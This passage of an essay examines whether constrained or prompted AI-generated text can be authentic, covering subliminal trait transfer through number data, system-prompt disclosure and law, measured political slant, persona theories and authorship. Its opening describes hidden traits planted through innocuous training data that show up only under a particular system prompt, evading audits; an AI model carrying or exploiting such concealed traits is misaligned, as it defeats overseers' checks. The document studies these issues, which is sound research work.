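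A reader could not tell from those numbers that the teacher had been given an instruction about cats. One proposed explanation is that a model's probabilities for numbers and words are entangled. In this account, the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and training the student to match those picks also makes it more likely to produce "cat".

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and the best adapter rank varied by animal. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in 50.4% of replies with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

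They call the effect an artifact of LoRA, which fits the open models they studied. But LoRA is a common method, and Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1, which they trained through an OpenAI service whose workings aren't public. The effect's dependence on the system prompt also makes it harder for auditors to detect. In one version of the wolf experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of replies under the prompt used in training and 0.9% under another, so a test with the wrong prompt would have missed the trait.

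In one case, examining a model's weights worked better than reading its training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues built an agent that identified a preference for cats in a model trained on numbers, without asking the model any questions.

### Published prompts and legal rules

Disclosure could prevent some tampering, because a constraint that users know about doesn't meet the definition. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that in November 2025 xAI and Anthropic published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic's published prompts did not apply to the service that other firms use to build products on its models. Some companies also publish a specification of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Outsiders can test a model against such a document, but it describes the behaviour the developer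 intends, which training may not produce.

Legal rules cover parts of the problem:

| Rule | What it asks for | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) | Federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral | Chatbots for the public; slants that no developer intended |
| US budget office memorandum (December 2025) | Vendors supply basic documents about a model, and agencies may request more, including prompts | Tests of whether a disclosed prompt works |
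| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025, voluntary) | Developers of the most advanced models give evaluators a specification that includes the system prompt | Disclosure to users; prompts that deploying firms add; later changes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (adopted 2024) | Providers tell people when they are dealing with an AI and mark generated content | The slant of the text |

The executive order comes closest to the definition of tampering. It forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output, unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor may therefore sell a slanted model if users can easily see the slant. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), so vendors may watch for a leftward slant more closely than a rightward one. Its rule on truthfulness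 covers how a model responds to factual questions and doesn't mention refusals, so America.gov's silence about 2020 may not break the rule even if the site runs on a purchased model.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires publishers that use AI to write about matters of public interest to say so, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Accurately labelling the hidden summariser's text as AI-written could satisfy this rule even if the text kept its slant. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems longer to comply with the marking rule.

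Neumann and colleagues warn that rules based on prompts can create a "compliance illusion", in which officials read a well-written prompt and assume that the model follows it. The studies they reviewed differ on how reliably models do this, especially when instructions conflict or a conversation is long. Publishing the three lines that xAI blamed in July 2025, for example, would have given readers very little idea of what Grok was going to write.

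They recommend combining disclosure with tests of behaviour and a record of every change to the prompt. With such a record, outsiders could ask the same questions after each change, and the dispute over America.gov would have been easier to settle. The record would still not reveal a slant in the model's weights.

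## Whether constrained text can be authentic

Readers can learn from a published prompt that somebody constrained a text, but whether the text is authentic depends on what "authentic" means. Dutton (2003), in *Authenticity in Art*, calls it a "dimension word", a term he borrows from the philosopher J.L. Austin for a word whose meaning is unclear until we know which feature of the thing is in question. A Vermeer forged by Han van Meegeren is a fake Vermeer and also an authentic van Meegeren. Windsor and García-Carril Puy (2026), in *Authenticity in aesthetics*, give a more general definition, that to call something authentic is to assert that it really has some relevant feature it is purported to have.

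For generated text, four such features matter:

- Provenance: the text comes from where it is said to come from. Dutton calls this nominal authenticity.
- Faithfulness: the text represents the person or group it speaks for.
- Expression: the text states the speaker's own commitments. This is close to Dutton's expressive authenticity, which concerns whether a work truly expresses the values and beliefs of a person or society.
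- Integrity: nobody has tampered with the text or the model behind it.

Dutton argues in *Artistic Crimes* that a work of art is also a performance, and that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. He is responding to the doubt that provenance should matter at all. A forged painting looks the same after it is exposed, so critics who praised it and then changed their minds seem to have valued something other than the painting. Dutton's argument also applies to prose. A page in Virginia Woolf's style was an invention in 1925, but the same page from a fine-tuned model is an imitation that anyone can buy cheaply.

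### The argument against constraints

Someone who thinks that constraints destroy authenticity could argue as follows:

1. A model trained on a broad range of human writing gives a fair sample of that writing.
2. A constraint narrows the sample to a part.
3. Readers take the part for the whole.
4. Text that readers take for something it is not is inauthentic.

The argument concludes that constrained text is inauthentic. This is persuasive for a news summariser with a hidden slant, because its readers think they are getting the day's news but get only one side of it. But the argument is supposed to apply to every constraint, including a prompt that asks the model to write as Freud.

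### The missing neutral baseline

The training text was never a fair sample, because people in developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of it and developers select what goes in. Post-training then favours a single persona, the default assistant. In *From conflict to concealment*, Hejazi, Franch and colleagues argue that ordinary assistants already cause the problem attributed to constraints. They say the assistant offers a "universal culture" without conflict or local detail, and that users mistake this fragment for human culture in general.

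Defaults also differ between makers. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, using requests as plain as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourably the writer of the description seemed to regard the person. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. Chinese models prompted in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably, with some exceptions.

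That comparison changes both the maker and the language, and language alone also affected the ratings. Comparing American models in English holds the language constant. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. But the models from Anthropic and OpenAI were similar to Grok, which few people would have predicted from the companies' reputations. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how the models rate text rather than from the descriptions themselves. The models date from 2024, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes. Their results are good evidence that models' defaults differ, but weaker evidence for the title's claim about creators.

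The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Its co-author Tijl De Bie told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved".

A single model's default views aren't fixed either. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon'* (La Banca, 2026) reports that all 21 models in a Brazilian study shifted towards the user's bias. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven open models in 14 languages and found that answers varied by language and that larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left.

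Any measure of slant needs a baseline. In an invented example, a model supports a carbon tax in 60% of its answers, while 75% of people who write about the tax online, 45% of voters and 90% of economists support it. The model leans against the tax compared with online writers or economists, but in favour of it compared with voters. Choosing a baseline therefore means judging whose opinions should count.

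Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no choice would be neutral. Moderate views are political too, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality puts tolerance and civility ahead of other values. Nobody could confirm that a developer had achieved neutrality, because outsiders can't fully know its intentions or foresee an answer's effects. Language models add their own difficulty, since a model that is neutral on average can still give a user a one-sided reply.

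They don't conclude that developers should give up. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to get closer to it:

| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives a related fact instead | Answering a question about how much schools should get with the current share may sound like approval of it |
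| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out every reasonable view | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A label tells the reader that a reply is slanted | The reply is still slanted |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets much the same answer | The model can't adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own lean | Users hear fewer opposing views |
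| System transparency | The developer documents the model's lean and its sources | The lean can still influence users |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leans compete | Users may get contradictory answers and not know each model's lean |

These approximations don't all lie on one scale. One is to give everyone the same answer and another is to give each user an answer that user finds agreeable, but a model can't do both on the same question.

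Fisher and colleagues also tested some models. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o gave several reasonable views 99.3% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without flagging it in about 21% of its answers. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement. On questions about universal human rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views 68.8% of the time. This standard depends on someone's judgment that a carbon tax needs opposing views but the right not to be tortured doesn't.

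A defender of the argument could make the weaker claim that a general model is broader than a constrained one. This is usually true, and it explains why a hidden constraint can mislead people. But on this view, a constraint only adds one more selection to the several that already shaped the general model. If selection alone made text inauthentic, no language model could produce authentic text.

### When narrowing makes text more faithful

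A person who wants to know what a psychoanalyst would say gets little help from a model that gives psychoanalytic answers 30% of the time. Suppose real analysts explain dreams psychoanalytically in 90% of their answers and mention stress or sleep in the rest. If μ is the model's share of psychoanalytic answers, and only that share counts, the KL divergence of the analysts' distribution *t* from the model's distribution *p* is

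$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,p)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{\mu}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{1-\mu}$$

With μ at 30%, the divergence is 0.79 nats. If a constraint raises μ to 80%, the divergence falls to 0.04 nats, even though the constrained model is now 0.53 nats from the general model. Distance from the general model is therefore a poor measure of inauthenticity. At 100% the divergence becomes infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to answers that real analysts sometimes give.

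The same reasoning supports models built for one culture. Buyl and colleagues think their findings may persuade governments to encourage home-grown models that better reflect local views, particularly for languages with little text online. One model they tested, Teuken, was meant to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and it differed considerably from the others when prompted in French or Spanish.

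However, the argument against constraints has some force because somebody has to choose the target. A government that sponsors a model of the national culture could leave out dissidents, and the result would be faithful only to the official version. An honest attempt can also produce a caricature. Ziaei found that fine-tuning on survey answers erased much of the disagreement within some countries. A narrowed text can be called faithful only after somebody has compared it with the people it represents, including their disagreements.

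### What disclosure can fix

Readers who know that a text gives only one side have no reason to take it for a full account. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's political lean by subject, such as economic and social questions, and list likely sources of that lean, including the training data and the people who rated the model's replies. Different countries would need different labels. Readers would learn much more from such a label than from a notice that the model can make mistakes.

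There are two good objections to relying on labels. First, people who know about a slant can still be influenced by it, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, citing the earlier experiment in which participants divided a mayor's budget. Second, labels can be removed or forged. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, points out that paraphrasing removes watermarks (statistical patterns hidden in the choice of words) and that people can forge a tag stating where a text came from. A student can also paste a paragraph from a labelled Freud tutor into an essay without the label.

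The objection about influence is serious, but it concerns persuasion rather than authenticity. A novel can change a reader's opinion of war even though she knows it is invented, and nobody has deceived her about what she was reading. The objection about lost labels does concern authenticity, because the next reader may not know that the text was written under a constraint. Disclosure therefore protects the person who uses the model better than it protects the people who later receive the text.

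### Fiction, ghostwriters and mistaken readers

The title page of *Robinson Crusoe* (1719) credited the book to Crusoe himself, and some early readers believed it. Few people would now call the novel inauthentic for that reason. The philosopher Alessandro Bertinetto notes that art is the realm of fiction, and that a story can be false without failing as art.

A defender can reply that readers don't mistake most fiction for something else. Ghostwriting is harder to account for. When a politician's memoir is ghostwritten, many readers wrongly assume that she wrote the sentences, yet the book may state her commitments accurately, and she has to answer for it.

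Srivastava argues that machine text differs from ghostwritten text because the latter still reflects "a coherent cognitive source". The difference is real when someone publishes a model's output unread, but much smaller when a person decides what to say, has a model draft it, corrects the draft and signs it. That person has a stronger claim to the text than a politician would have to a ghostwritten memoir she never read.

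The claim about mistaken readers also needs revising. A parody is no less authentic because someone misses the word "parody" at the top of the page. Windsor and García-Carril Puy's definition depends on what a thing is purported to be, not on what a reader believes it is. The claim should therefore be that text is inauthentic when somebody presents it as something it is not, either explicitly or by leaving a natural assumption uncorrected. The revised argument is still an objection to the hidden summariser and the forged Johnson essay, but no longer to the labelled tutor or the novel, and it gives no reason to object to constraints in general.

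### Whether a model has a voice of its own to betray

Another objection is that a constraint makes the model write against its own voice. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that it has one. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor with no fixed part. At each point, the model maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation, and each new word narrows that range.

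Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions to explain a chatbot's character. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. If a user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. The researchers think a chatbot's character works the same way. In their view, a user who coaxes threats out of a chatbot hasn't uncovered its real nature, because "it is role-play all the way down".

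Their paper concerns the base model, however, while post-training is meant to make one character far more likely than the rest. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, distinguish several positions. On the "parrot view", the output is only a statistical pattern and has no speaker. On the simulator view, which they attribute to Shanahan and colleagues, one can talk of beliefs, but only as the character's. The persona selection view of Marks and colleagues adds that internal representations of characters drive the behaviour, and leaves open whether there is also an agent behind the character. Berger and Dung note that Shanahan has since suggested that some chatbots may be best understood as having intentions.

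Some evidence suggests that post-trained models have a stable character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that these models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are generating a text themselves. The paper also measures how unexpected each token of a text written by a model in another role is to the same model as the Assistant. The text was surprising at first and became less so as evidence of the other role built up. The paper concludes that if a post-trained model has a self, it is the Assistant.

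*ANIMASK* (2026) examines how much of a model's default behavior remains when it plays a persona. The study turned 40 books and scripts into simulated worlds, stopped each story partway and had six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decision points, it compared what a character did with what the model did without the persona. In about three of four choices, the model's default was already acceptable for the persona. Where the two differed, the model held back when the persona would have pressed on. The resulting stories were flatter and cooler than the original continuations and left more tensions unresolved.

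A model's caution can therefore carry over from one role to another, but a voice with commitments requires more than a disposition. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) points out that the assistant has a defined job but no life story, memories of earlier conversations or fixed view of its own nature. Its political answers shift with the user, and its persona can drift during a conversation. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models showed little consistent ability to recognise their own outputs, which fits poorly with the findings about self-recognition.

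Philosophers also disagree about what the voice would belong to. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends "realism about characters", the view that users really are talking to a character that has a mind. Jonathan Birch has objected that several models may produce one character's replies, which leaves no continuous mind behind them. The paper replies that a character's mind was never part of any particular model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" that has quasi-beliefs and belongs to the memory of one conversation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further for language agents, programs that combine a language model with goals and memories stored in plain English. It argues that many theories of belief and desire imply that such agents have beliefs and desires.

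If, as one of these views holds, the speaker belongs to a single conversation, then a prompt that opens the conversation with a Freud persona helps to create the speaker, and there is no earlier speaker for it to silence. Changing the assistant's persona by fine-tuning could more plausibly be called a betrayal, because it replaces a character that many conversations share. But developers created that character with the same kind of training.

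The forum post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* raises the related question of whether a model can portray the Assistant inaccurately. A model that plays John F. Kennedy can get him wrong, because there was a real man to compare the portrayal with. The Assistant has only ever been a construct of the model, so perhaps there is no difference between the model's idea of the Assistant and the Assistant itself. If so, the model can't portray the Assistant inaccurately, though the Assistant can still differ from its developer's published description.

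Whether constrained text can be authentic may be hard to settle by experiment. Berger and Dung warn that role-play looks very much like intentional behaviour, and that people who explain a model's behaviour as role-play often don't make clear what they predict. A reasonable test of commitment would be whether the model keeps a position under rewording, pressure and a change of role, and whether the position affects what the model does as well as what it writes. Caution arguably passes this test, but the default assistant's political opinions don't.

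### Text without a speaker

Readers usually want to know whether a person takes responsibility for a text. Srivastava starts from Austin and John Searle's theory of speech acts, which holds that people use words to do things such as promise, ask and declare. A promise works because the person who makes it is bound by it. When a model produces the words and nobody adopts them, responsibility could lie with the person who wrote the prompt, the company that trained the model or the people who wrote the training text, and readers can't easily hold any of them to what the text says.

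He proposes a measure of the uncertainty, which he calls authorship entropy. For a text $T$ and possible authors $a$,

$$H(A\mid T)=-\sum_a P(a\mid T)\log_2 P(a\mid T)$$

If a reader thinks there is a 98% chance that a friend wrote an email and a 2% chance that a particular model did, the entropy of the reader's belief about the source is 0.14 bits. If the two are equally likely, it is 1 bit. It would be zero for a text that everyone knows a machine wrote, so low entropy shows that the source is clear and has no bearing on expression.

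Srivastava's main remedy is "proof of interaction", a secure record that a person edited or approved a text. He concedes that people could fake the edits. The record would restore accountability, but it couldn't establish that the person meant what they approved.

He also reports the opposing case. Corporate reports and technical manuals rarely had a single voice even before language models, and models help people with disabilities and those writing in a second language take part in public debate. Someone who knows what she thinks but can't put it into good English may express herself better with a model. His own paper supports the point, because he disclosed using AI tools for literature search, proofreading and code, and readers still know whom to hold responsible for the argument.

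### Five cases

The table applies the four senses to five uses of constrained text. "Yes" means that the text is authentic in that sense.

| Case | Provenance | Faithfulness | Expression | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist's model of her own prose | If she is open about how she wrote the book | Probably, in style | If she revises and accepts the text | Yes |
| A labelled Freud tutor | Yes | If it matches his writings | It claims none | Yes |
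| A secretly slanted encyclopedia | Yes | No | Yes, for its publisher | No |
| A dead author's licensed bot | If labelled | In style at most, on new subjects | No | If nobody secretly edits his views |
| A condolence letter written by AI | Doubtful | If the details are true | If the sender means it | Usually |

The novelist is in the best position of the people discussed here, because she can read each page and reject what she wouldn't have written. Fine-tuned models can imitate a style well enough to win over expert readers, so faithfulness to her style is realistic. But a model trained on her earlier books imitates how she used to write, and if she accepts its pages too easily, her writing may stop changing. Putting her name on the cover is also a problem, since most people who buy the novel will assume she wrote it herself.

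The tutor's label makes clear where its answers come from, so nobody mistakes them for the school's own beliefs. The answers must still be accurate. Freud revised his theories repeatedly, so a tutor that mixes his views from 1895 with those from 1920 would teach students a combination he never held at one time, and an honest label doesn't excuse that. The label should also include the period the tutor covers and where students can check its answers.

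The encyclopedia is the worst of the five, even though it really comes from the publisher named on its cover and expresses that publisher's convictions very accurately. The publisher presents it as representative of informed opinion, which it isn't, and has hidden the constraint from readers who would want to know about it. The publisher's sincerity doesn't excuse this. If the publisher announced the slant, the same articles could form an honest partisan reference book.

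A licence for the dead author's bot settles who may profit from it, and perhaps whether he would have agreed, but it doesn't make the bot's new opinions his. Scholars can compare the bot's answers with his books on subjects he wrote about, but the bot can only extrapolate on later ones, and no one can ask him whether it is right. His heirs may also want to remove his uglier views, and a reader who thinks the bot represents him faithfully would want to know that. The most defensible version would quote him where it can and mark everything else as a guess.

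The condolence letter is the hardest case. Srivastava raises a similar problem, asking what a judge should make of a beautifully written letter of remorse if the system that generated it has no experience of remorse. The offender may still feel remorse, and a grieving friend may likewise mean every word of a condolence letter that a model drafted. If she read it, corrected any errors and would say the same in person, it expresses her feelings. If the model made up a fond memory of the dead man and she left it in, the letter is false even if she meant well.

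Even a true and heartfelt condolence letter can mislead the widow who receives it if a language model drafted it, because a signed personal letter implies that the sender found the words. People value such letters partly because someone struggled to write them. A printed sympathy card doesn't have this problem, because everyone knows that the sender only chose the verse.
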